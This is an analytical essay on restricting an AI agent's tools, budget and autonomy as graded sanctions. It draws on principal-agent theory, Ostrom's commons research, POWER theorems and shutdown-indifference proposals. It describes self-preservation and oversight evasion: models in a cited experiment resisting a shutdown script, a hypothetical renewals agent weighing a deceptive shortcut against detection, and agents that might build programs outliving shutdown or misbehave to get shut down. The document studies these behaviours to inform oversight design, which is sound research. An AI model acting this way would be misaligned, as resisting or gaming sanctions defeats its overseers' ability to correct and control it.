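# Restricting permissions, autonomy and resources as graded sanctions against AI agents

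## AI agents, their principals and sanctions that come in degrees

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person or a firm and works towards it over many steps with little human help. Companies use such agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. When an agent breaks a rule, the company can switch it off. It can also keep the agent running but give it fewer tools or a smaller budget, or have a human read each message before it goes out. This milder course is restriction, or demotion. Employers do much the same with employees they want to discipline but keep, and the penalty comes in degrees, light for a small first offence and heavier for a fifth. Whether demotion can discipline an AI agent or only hinder its work depends on what the agent has to lose, which is much less clear than it is for an employee with a salary and a career.

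Most agents that companies now deploy are built around a large language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and it can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person agrees. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services. Both layers are separate from the model, so a company can narrow an agent's powers by changing the software, without retraining the model.

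Reid and colleagues also caution that by "plan" they mean only output that people would associate with planning if a human produced it. "Want" and "value" need the same caution. A goal-directed agent is a system that picks its actions by how far it expects them to advance some outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

Economists and lawyers used the word "agent" long before software agents existed. They call the party that assigns work the principal and the party that does it the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies principal-agent theory to AI, using the example of a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not specified which methods are off limits and will not see most of what the agent does. Conduct that the principal cannot observe is called hidden action, and it was a problem before AI.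 For example, a company that hires an outside engineer because it lacks the knowledge itself often cannot tell whether the engineer followed the safety standards. Kolt argues that AI agents make the problem worse because they may work at a speed and scale that no human supervisor can follow, and sometimes in ways that nobody would have predicted.

A principal that cannot monitor everything an agent does can still penalise the misconduct it detects. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), which deals with agents that coordinate against the rules, defines sanctions as penalties that follow detection and make the expected payoff of an offence lower than the payoff of compliance. The definition also applies to most other misconduct. The difficulty is that the payoff is the agent's own, so a penalty lowers it only if the agent counts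 the penalty as a loss.

The economic theory of principals and agents is of limited help here. Its models mostly assume that the principal knows which actions are open to the agent, that the agent is no cleverer than the principal, and that somebody will enforce the contract. Small changes in a model's set-up can also change its results considerably. AI agents earn no wage, but this is a lesser obstacle because the wage in these models can stand for anything the agent wants, including computing power. The agent must still want something, and the theory assumes that it does.

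### What a principal can take away

The most direct restriction removes a tool or a permission. An agent that handles refunds might lose access to the payment system, so it can still draft a refund but a person has to issue it. Idowu and colleagues list several such measures under "capability sanctions", including cutting an agent's communication channels, closing its access to shared memory and revoking its right to call particular programs.

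A principal can also cut an agent's budget, for example by reducing the $100,000 available to Kolt's retail agent to $10,000. Limiting the agent's computing time or the number of requests it may send in an hour similarly restricts how much work it can do.

A principal can also reduce an agent's freedom from supervision. The agent may keep all its tools and money, but a person must now approve each message before it goes out, whereas before the agent sent messages unread. This also burdens the principal, because someone has to read the messages.

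Not every penalty for an AI agent is a restriction in this sense. Idowu and colleagues describe three grades of exclusion from a shared platform. Soft exclusion is a restriction, because the agent keeps working, but only in a sandbox or probationary pool and under closer scrutiny. Hard exclusion removes the agent for a fixed period, and debarment removes it permanently. Both stop the agent from working on the platform at all, so they are closer to shutdown than to demotion. Both also have human precedents. The World Bank, for example, debarred the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airports project.

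### Why fines and prison have no obvious hold

Kolt reviews the ways the law already holds agents accountable for misconduct. The principal can end the relationship, and the state can impose fines, revoke a licence or hold the agent criminally liable. Agents also face informal sanctions, such as a ruined reputation. Ending the relationship with an AI agent may be expensive if the agent does high-stakes work, and a capable agent might resist. AI agents do not by default place an explicit value on money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter one. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Reputational damage would also fail to deter an agent that is insensitive to its reputation.

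Kolt notes some objections to this in footnotes. Lawrence Solum pointed out in the 1990s that corporations raise a similar difficulty, yet the law still punishes them. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that the makers of AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations and might train their agents to take account of them. These are fair replies, but in both cases the penalty works through people. A fine affects a corporation's shareholders and managers, while reputational harm affects an AI agent's developer, who may or may not retrain it.

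Lemley and Casey argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if the penalty is part of the robot's algorithm. Simulation evidence indicates that penalties work when designers meet this condition. Idowu and colleagues report a study by Chica and others of pricing programs that learn by trial and error in a repeated market. Without a penalty, the programs reliably learned to collude. The experimenters then added a penalty to the learning rule that applied whenever a platform priced above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they raised the penalty, and approached zero when it was large. The penalty worked because the designers wrote it into the quantity the programs were learning to maximise. Anyone who trains a model can use this method. A firm that rents a finished agent usually cannot change the learning rule, so it must use a penalty that the agent is already built to avoid.

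Kolt warns that building agents to value their own money or liberty, so that there is something to confiscate, could backfire. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a program that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else, which is the problem agency law exists to solve. A purchasing agent with its own money, for instance, has a reason to take a kickback. An agent that values its freedom is worse still, because it has a reason to resist being switched off. In making a mild punishment possible, the principal may have weakened its ability to shut the agent down as a last resort.

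Kolt also objects to sanctions of every kind on the ground that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case has no bad motive for a threat to change. Restriction is still useful in such cases, because an agent with fewer powers does less damage whatever it chooses. This is containment rather than deterrence, in which the agent chooses differently because it expects a penalty.

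Lemley and Casey write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Kolt reads this as a reason why ordinary incentives fail, but it can also be read as a reason why restricting an agent's access might work. An agent whose goal is to renew contracts needs a way to reach customers, so its access to the mail system has instrumental value, meaning value as a means to a goal. Losing that access costs the agent renewals, which are all it is programmed to maximize, so the sanction doesn't depend on the agent also being programmed to value money. Kolt's list of penalties for human agents includes the loss of a licence, which is the penalty most similar to demotion, but his case against punishing AI agents is based on money, liberty and reputation.

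### Where graded sanctions come from

The idea that penalties should start low and climb owes much of its standing to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, all of which their users had kept going for very long periods with little help from outside authorities. Each user could gain by taking more than a fair share, yet most kept to the rules. Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from these cases. The fifth is graduated sanctions, under which other users, or officials accountable to them, are likely to penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence. She called the list speculative and did not claim its items were necessary for success. She had also chosen the cases because they had lasted.

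Ostrom was surprised by how small the first penalties were. In the Japanese villages, the detectives who patrolled the commons collected sake from offenders and kept it. She returned to the point in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), noting that the first sanction is often too low to change whether cheating is worthwhile for someone tempted to do it. A penalty that small should be useless as a deterrent, but she reads it as information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and so that the monitors would probably catch other people too. The offender also learns that the neighbours still extend their trust and want only a token in return. A heavy fine on someone who made a mistake or had a bad year may cause resentment and make them less likely to obey afterwards. Penalties rise with repeated offences, up to banishment.

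One part of this applies to software without any assumption about what the agent wants. Idowu and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that an AI agent meant to coordinate with others and did not arrive at a profitable pattern by accident. A principal that will sometimes punish the wrong agent, or punish an accident, does better if its first penalty is small and easy to reverse.

The rest of Ostrom's explanation depends on facts about people. Her farmers shared a past and expected their grandchildren to work the same land. They cared about their reputations, and they kept the rules as long as most of their neighbours did. An AI agent may have no memory of its last offence and may not keep a stable identity. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on one model by deploying a version with a clean record and parameters that differ by one per cent.

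Ostrom's own cases also show that, even among people, small first penalties suit only offences that the victims can survive. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, one farmer who broke the dikes could do the others so much harm that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

Several designers have applied Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions directly to AI. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, starts with warnings and moves through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. It weights abuse of the system more heavily than faulty content. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models the principle in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Each player carries a count of past betrayals,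 and a higher count brings more years in jail. The count can fade with time, so that a first mistake can be forgiven. The paper concludes that forward-looking AI systems will avoid conduct that builds up penalties. That may be true, but the players avoid jail because the rules of the game define jail time as a loss. For an agent working in a company, somebody has to establish what would count as a comparable loss.

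### An agent with two hundred contracts

For example, a company has 200 customers whose contracts are about to lapse, and it gives an AI agent ten working days to renew as many as it can. With full permissions, the agent renews 10 a day, so 100 customers remain when time runs out. If a human must approve each message, it renews 4 a day. The agent therefore loses six renewals for each day under approval, and it can't make them up later because it already works as fast as it can on every other day.

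On one of the ten days, the agent has a single chance to take a forbidden shortcut, such as sending a message that invents a deadline. The shortcut brings 6 extra renewals, which stand even if the company finds out, because the customers have already signed. The company has a one-half probability of catching the agent at the end of that day. If it does, it requires human approval for every message through the end of day ten.

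The set-up favours the company in some ways, because the company knows what the forbidden act is, never accuses an innocent agent, and always carries out its threat. But the company cannot take back what the shortcut earned, and it has only restriction to discourage the agent from taking it. The agent has no money to forfeit, no reputation to protect and no plans for day eleven. Even a complete shutdown would matter to it only through the number of renewals, as would anything else the company did. The question is what restriction can do to an agent that cares about renewals but not about continuing to exist.

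## What tools, budgets and freedom from supervision are worth to an agent

The instrumental value of a capability is how much more an agent can expect to achieve with it than without it. Over ten days, the renewals agent can expect to secure 100 renewals with full permissions, but only 40 if a person has to approve every message from the start. Being able to send messages without approval is therefore worth 60 renewals to the agent over ten days, and 6 when one day is left. These figures assume that nobody else renews the contracts the agent misses.

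A resource's worth to an agent is the value of the agent's best plan with it minus the value of its best plan without it. An agent that loses its mail access will use the telephone if it has one, so it loses only the difference in value between those two plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes the value of information in the same way, as the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with the information minus that of the best decisions it can make without it. By this measure, information never has negative value, because an agent can ignore what it does not need, and it has zero value if it would change none of the agent's decisions.

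Both results also apply to tools and budgets, but they depend on the same idealised assumptions, one of which is that other parties cannot see inside the agent. If customers trust an agent more because it cannot send a message without a person's approval, removing that requirement may leave the agent worse off.

How much a restriction penalizes an agent depends on how useful the thing taken away was for the agent's goals, so the same restriction can be a heavy penalty for one agent and no penalty for another. This would be less of a problem for the principal if tools and money were useful for nearly every goal, and according to a well-known argument they are.

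### The argument that resources help with most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he gives the example of a robot that only plays chess. He expects it to try to steal computers and electricity, even though nobody gave it a desire for them.

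Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent has a goal, but it doesn't depend on what the goal is or how engineers built the agent. Space, time, energy and matter have many uses, so an agent with more of them can do everything it could do before and some things besides. For almost every goal, some of those additional things serve the goal better. If these premises hold, and the improvement outweighs what the agent gives up to get the resources, agents with very different goals will have reason to gather the same resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He prefers not to speak of "drives" because an agent can have good reason to do something without having a drive to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

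The premise about the effort of acquiring resources is the most likely to fail. Bostrom accepts that an agent without an easy way to acquire resources, or without the technology to use them, may often find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort. This matters less for restriction, because the principal has already given the agent tools and money. To keep them, the agent only has to give up whatever it would have gained by breaking the rules.

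A resource's worth to an agent also depends on how long the agent can use it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, argues that an efficiency improvement is worth more the sooner a system makes it, because the improvement takes resources once and brings benefits for as long as the system runs. The renewals agent's freedom from approval likewise loses value over time, at a rate of 6 renewals a day.

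### POWER, an average over many goals

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words, while *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, gave an early mathematical model in which an agent allocates resources among the regions of a divided world. Most later work builds on the model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes most of it away.

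Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states and rules for how the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. The POWER of a state is:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state in which the agent starts. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step away counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. $R$ is a reward function, and $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over the reward functions the agent might have. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect to collect from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward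 for already being in $s$, because the agent cannot control it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions in $\mathcal D$. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per future step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

Suppose an agent has permanently lost permission to send mail and can only write drafts. Its reward for drafting is $r$ at every future step, where $r$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so its POWER, the average over all goals, is 1/2. An agent that still has the permission can either keep drafting or switch permanently to sending, which has its own reward, drawn independently in the same way. It will choose the option with the higher reward, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so that average is $\int_0^1(1-x^2)\,dx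 = 2/3$. The permission to send is therefore worth $2/3-1/2=1/6$.

That sixth is an average across goals. Half of the goals reward drafting more than sending, and an agent with one of those goals loses nothing when the company removes its permission to send. Agents with the other goals lose 1/3 on average. A company disciplining a single agent can't tell from POWER which half that agent's goal is in.

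By the same calculation, an agent that can choose among $n$ states, each of which it can reach immediately and stay in, has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$. Removing one of two options lowers POWER by 1/6, but removing one of ten lowers it by only 1/110. An agent with many tools therefore loses little, on average over goals like these, when its principal removes one.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing from a temporary penalty if it can regain the permission immediately. A restriction is a real loss only if it lasts for a good part of the period the agent cares about, which is easier to achieve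 with a ten-day deadline than with an open-ended task.

POWER depends on the distribution of goals, $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ contains only a goal that rewards a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any goal and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one state offers copies of all the useful options of another, at least as many of the resulting goals give the first state more POWER as give the second more. Related theorems show that keeping options open tends to be optimal for most goals in this sense, and that under further conditions the same is true of avoiding shutdown.

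The theorems are about optimal behaviour in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expect their main conclusions to generalise. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. If he is right, the theorems are weak evidence about how a language model that answers email will behave.

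### Which of two restrictions is heavier

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. Unlike Turner, he does not assume that goals consist of rewards collected step by step. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, no agent can expect to do worse in it, and an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it than the other.

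When the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller on every side, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others is strictly better off with the larger set. Whatever it would pick from the smaller set, it can find a lottery in the larger one that shifts a little more probability towards an outcome it likes better. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power enlarge an agent's options in roughly this way, although he admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

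A principal that knows little about an agent's goal therefore has some reason to cut its budget before its tools. A smaller budget makes the agent less effective at most things, while removing a tool may block something the agent was never going to do. Tarsney's results also imply that adding a restriction to existing ones makes the sanction at least as severe, provided that the agent could have chosen not to use what it lost. For example, an agent that has lost its mail access and half its budget can expect to do no better than one that has lost only its mail access, if it could have left the extra money unspent.

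Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical of results like these. He argues that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. This objection would be serious if the aim were to predict what unknown machines will do, but it is less serious for a principal choosing a penalty, because the penalty only has to impose a real loss, even if an obvious one. The principal still has to check that a given tool gives the agent power in this sense.

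Most choices are between restrictions that affect different capabilities, where neither restriction includes the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can settle all such cases without some knowledge of the agent's goals. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, for example, an agent in one position can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

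An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster does better in the position where it can rule that disaster out, because elsewhere it faces a 1/6 risk. An agent that only wants one prize does better where it can raise its chance of the prize to 1/2, because ruling something out gives it a chance of at most 1/3. A company might face the same difficulty in choosing whether to remove an agent's power to recall a mistaken offer, which protects against the worst result, or its power to grant discounts, which improves the chance of the best one.

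So no single scale of restrictions can be correct for every agent. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any goal would make attractive, but an agent with a mailbox and ten working days has no such chance. The objection is weaker where the principal knows the agent's goal, because Tarsney assumes almost complete ignorance of that goal. A company that has told its agent to renew as many contracts as possible knows much more.

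### From a loss to a motive

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis and thinks that people move too easily from the first to the second. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across many goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

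Thorstad disputes the argument that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Much of his case is that a moderate interest in money or options is very different from an interest in world domination. A moderate interest can be enough for a sanction to work, because the agent only has to want to keep its present permissions more than it wants the gains from an offence.

An approval requirement would hinder the agent's goal by reducing its renewals by six a day. The threat of this requirement changes the agent's conduct only if the agent considers the lost renewals when it chooses, and gives them enough weight against everything else that affects the choice. An agent with a strong commitment to honesty might refuse an instruction to mislead customers and accept the demotion. Another agent might not weigh consequences in this way at all, and continue with a familiar pattern of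 work whatever the company threatens. The restriction would still reduce that agent's renewals by six a day, but it would only limit what the agent could do, without deterring it.

Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Most of the shuffled goals favour keeping options open, but that is little evidence of what an agent will do if its training gave it one particular goal and would not easily have given it the others. To illustrate the weakness of counting, he replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's model with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but it gives up the counting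 on which the conclusion about shutdown depends.

A principal that measures a sanction by the number of permissions it removes can overestimate how much the agent loses. An agent with forty nearly identical report templates loses almost nothing if the principal deletes thirty-nine of them.

Knowing the assigned goal may not be enough either, because an agent can learn a different one in training. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Langosco and others in which a program trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Taking away its keys would have penalized that program, while locking away the chests would not. Thorstad doubts that large language models will make such crude errors, partly because GPT-4o readily explained to him why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is weak evidence, because a model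 that can explain a mistake in conversation may still make it when using tools to carry out a task.

A company can run an agent with and without a tool and compare the results. The difference measures what the tool is worth for the goal the company assigned. It measures what the tool is worth to the agent itself only if the agent is pursuing that goal.

### Goals with a limit and goals without one

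The loss also depends on how much of its goal the agent wants to achieve. Suppose the renewals agent works freely for $t$ days and then needs approval for every message until day ten. If it gets 10 renewals a day while free and 4 a day while restricted, its total is $10t+4(10-t)=40+6t$. The agent might want as many renewals as possible, or it might want only 60, in which case it might or might not value a total just below 60.

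| Free days before the restriction | Total renewals | Loss if the agent wants as many as possible | Loss if it wants 60 and values each one up to 60 | Result if only 60 or more will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 | Failure |
| 2 | 52 | 48 | 8 | Failure |
| 3 | 58 | 42 | 2 | Failure |
| 4 | 64 | 36 | 0 | Success |
| 9 | 94 | 6 | 0 | Success |

The agent that wants as many renewals as possible loses 6 for every restricted day, whenever the restriction starts. The agent that wants 60 loses nothing if the restriction starts after day four or any later day, because its total, $40+6t$, is then at least 60. If the restriction starts after day three, the agent finishes two short. That is a small loss if it values each renewal, but a total loss if it values only reaching 60, in which case starting the restriction one day later would have had no effect on its goal.

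Limited goals are common in ordinary work. An agent told to book one flight or correct one error has nothing more to gain once it has finished. Similarly, a purchasing agent that needs \$8,000 for its task loses nothing if its principal cuts its budget from \$100,000 to \$10,000.

Circumstances can also limit what an agent can achieve when its goal has no limit. If only 60 customers had contracts to renew, the agent that wants as many renewals as possible would be no worse off than the other agent after a restriction on day four.

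When outcomes are uncertain, spare capacity has some value even to an agent with a limited goal. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the mail system will fail for the last two days. If it fails, an unrestricted agent would still finish with 80 renewals, but an agent restricted after day four would finish with only 56. The restriction therefore reduces the agent's chance of reaching 60 from certainty to nine in ten. A restriction after day five would not reduce that chance, because the agent would finish with 62 even if the mail system failed.

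Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It could keep checking as long as this required no sacrifice and it had nothing better to do. On this view, a restriction always takes something of value from an agent that can never be completely certain of success. But Bostrom adds that the benefits of further tests diminish steeply, and an agent is unlikely to give up much to keep its hundredth test. For the same reason, the principal cannot rely on Tarsney's result about all-purpose resources here. More resources make an agent strictly better off only while it can still improve its chances, and an agent already certain of its 60 renewals cannot improve them.

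### Tools that matter to one task and not to another

Some goals depend on a single tool. If an agent's goal is to issue refunds itself, it needs the payment system for every refund. The company may call removing that permission a demotion, but until the agent gets it back, it can make no more progress towards its goal than if it had lost all its permissions.

Other tools have no bearing on the task, so losing them is no penalty. The renewals agent loses nothing without an image generator unless pictures help persuade customers. Bostrom makes the same point about intelligence, noting that an agent with reliable expert advice may hardly need it. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

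Most tools fall somewhere in between, and the value of each depends on what else the agent has. Suppose the renewals agent can renew 10 contracts a day by mail or 8 by telephone, but can use only one of them at a time. It loses no renewals if the telephone is removed, 2 a day if the mail is removed, and all 10 if both are removed. Having the telephone reduces the loss from removing the mail, whether or not the company knows the agent has a telephone. If the agent instead needs both the mail system and the list of addresses to renew any contracts, removing either one prevents all 10 renewals, and removing the other afterwards has no further effect. A principal that removes tools one by one, and judges each by its importance on an ordinary day, can easily misjudge the penalty.

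Freedom from supervision is valuable partly because it lets an agent work faster. If the reviewer answers within seconds, or the deadline is far away, an agent that sends only acceptable messages loses very little when its messages need approval. An agent that relies on messages the reviewer would refuse also loses those messages. Review can also help the agent. Suppose an agent completes 10 renewals a day without review and 4 under approval, but one in five of its unreviewed renewals is void because it misquoted the price. If the agent counts only valid renewals and the reviewer catches every error, approval reduces its daily total from 8 to 4. An agent that makes no mistakes would lose 6 a day. If more than six in ten of its unreviewed renewals were void, the agent would do better under approval.

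## What an agent indifferent to its own survival stands to lose

An agent may miss customers while its actions require approval. If someone else handles them, the agent may or may not count their renewals as lost, depending on what exactly it values. At least three kinds of agent value their task but not their own survival, and they lose different amounts from the same penalty.

An outcome-valuing agent wants the contracts renewed and does not care who renews them. An own-work-valuing agent wants to renew them itself. A shutdown-indifferent agent values renewals while it runs, and counts being shut down as neither a gain nor a loss. None of the three values survival for its own sake, but the first two may still have reason to resist a shutdown, because it can prevent renewals they value.

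Economists separate similar motives in people. *An Investigation into the Sources and Implications of Pro-social Behaviour*, a University of Southampton research project on motivation at work, distinguishes action-oriented altruism, where the worker benefits from contributing to a cause, from output-oriented altruism, where the worker cares about the actual effect. If a hospital suspends a nurse and an equally good one takes her shifts, she loses something if her motive is action-oriented, but nothing if she cares only about the patients' recovery. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) models workers who have both motives in different degrees, and an AI agent's goal could be mixed in the same way.

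The renewals agent renews 10 contracts a day with full permissions and 4 under approval, so each remaining day under approval means 6 fewer renewals.

| Kind of agent | Shutdown, no replacement | Shutdown, equally able replacement | Restriction, no help | Restriction, others make up the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-valuing | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Own-work-valuing | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Shutdown-indifferent | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 if it counts only its own renewals, 0 if it counts everyone's |

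The agent that values its own work is the simplest to penalise, since its loss doesn't depend on what anyone else does. For the agent that values outcomes, the loss depends on the company's staffing. If a replacement renews 7 contracts a day, shutdown means 3 fewer renewals a day, a smaller loss than if the agent stayed on under approval without help. If the replacement renews 12, the agent gains from being shut down.

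There is some evidence that language models accept shutdown more readily when a better system will take over. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and others gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later told three leading models that a more capable system would replace them, and the resistance disappeared. An agent that values outcomes would behave this way. But the resistance also disappeared when the team only explained how to carry out the shutdown, so clearer instructions may account for both results.

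### Whether the agent would rather stop

For an agent indifferent to shutdown, restriction is the heavier penalty, because it is the only one of the two that takes away anything the agent values. Shutdown looks heavier because it leaves the agent no options, while a restriction leaves it some. In Turner's model, as Thorstad explains, shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so the agent loses all its options at once. Whether a shutdown-indifferent agent would rather stop than work under approval depends on how its designers made it indifferent. In each of the cases below, the agent has reached the end of day five and can expect 50 more renewals with full permissions or 20 under approval.

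One method gives being shut down a value of zero. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies idealised agents that maximise a stream of rewards. It shows that death, for such an agent, is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where its reward is always zero. An agent whose rewards are never negative therefore avoids certain death, and one whose rewards are always negative seeks it. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it does, because the reward for death stays at zero.

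If the renewals agent scores one point per renewal, it loses 50 points if it is stopped, so it is not indifferent to being stopped. If the designers subtract ten points from each day's score, a day with full permissions scores 0 and a day under approval scores −6. The agent then loses nothing if it is stopped and 30 points if it spends the five days under approval, so it would rather be stopped. If they subtract four points instead, a day with full permissions scores 6 and a day under approval scores 0, so the agent loses 30 points from either penalty and has no preference between them.

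An agent that would rather be shut down than restricted has a reason to misbehave again once the company requires it to get approval, because a second, worse offence might get it shut down. It may also do its job poorly. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents (2024)* describes an agent with negative rewards everywhere except at shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down when it should be working. Even the agent that scores 0 on a normal day would rather stop than work on a day when it expected only nine renewals.

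Another method compensates the agent for stopping. Under utility indifference, which *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) traces to Stuart Armstrong, an agent that is shut down receives the reward it would have expected had it kept running. With full permissions, the renewals agent would receive 50 for stopping after day five. If it is already under approval, the designers must choose whether to compensate it for the 20 renewals it could still make or the 50 it could have made with full permissions. Compensation of 20 gives it no reason to seek a stop, while 50 would leave it 30 better off if it stopped. Even if the designers chose 20, an agent that still had full permissions would prefer an immediate stop, worth 50, to a restriction that left it with 20.

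The baseline also matters when shutdown is the only sanction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers compensation equal to the value the agent would expect after reaching a state where someone could press the shutdown button, and finds that the agent may still have reason to avoid such states. *Human Control* (2023) adds that utility-indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction, so they may build other agents that ignore one. For example, the renewals agent might write a mailing program that keeps running after the company stops the agent.

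Designers could also make the agent act as if shutdown could never happen, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call "effective disbelief". This agent always plans as far as day ten. An approval requirement lowers what its plans can achieve by 6 a day, but the agent doesn't rank shutdown against restriction, because it treats shutdown as impossible.

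### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains why exact indifference is fragile. If an agent can rank every possible future and considers a short life and a long one equally good, it will prefer the short one as soon as the long one becomes any worse. An approval requirement makes the long life worse, so an agent that was exactly indifferent between stopping and running with full permissions will prefer stopping to running with that requirement.

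To avoid this, Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. His agent would prefer ten days with full permissions to five such days followed by five under approval. It would have no preference between either of these and a life that ended after day five, however much better or worse any of them became. By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent would choose at random if offered the two options directly. The agent therefore wouldn't prefer stopping to working under approval, but it would still be worse off working under approval than working the same number of days without it.

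With some further conditions, Thornley derives that the agent maximises its expected results while ignoring how likely each length of life is. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow shutdown, which gives it one paperclip now and a one-in-ten chance of surviving to make two more. Or it can resist, giving up the first paperclip to raise that chance to nine in ten. Resisting yields more paperclips on average (1.8 rather than 1.2), but the agent still allows shutdown because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip whether its life is short or long.

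The same reasoning makes shutdown useless as a threat. Suppose that on day five the agent can take the forbidden shortcut, which brings 6 extra renewals and a one-half chance that the company will shut it down that evening. An agent that maximised its own renewals would expect 81 with the shortcut and 100 without it, so it would decline. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length. If it stops after day five, it has 56 renewals with the shortcut and 50 without; if it runs to day ten, it has 106 and 100. It therefore takes the shortcut, provided that both lengths are possible whatever it does. If the company instead threatens to require approval for the agent's actions, the offence no longer affects how long the agent runs, so the agent has to count the renewals it would lose.

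Thorstad compares this way of thinking to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will either go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you will wish you had kept the money. The argument ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection about a driver who refuses to pay a shady character ten dollars to protect a parked car. The driver is making a mistake because he would rather pay than have his windscreen smashed, but Thornley's agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life. This is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't help a company that hoped to discipline the agent by threatening to shut it down.

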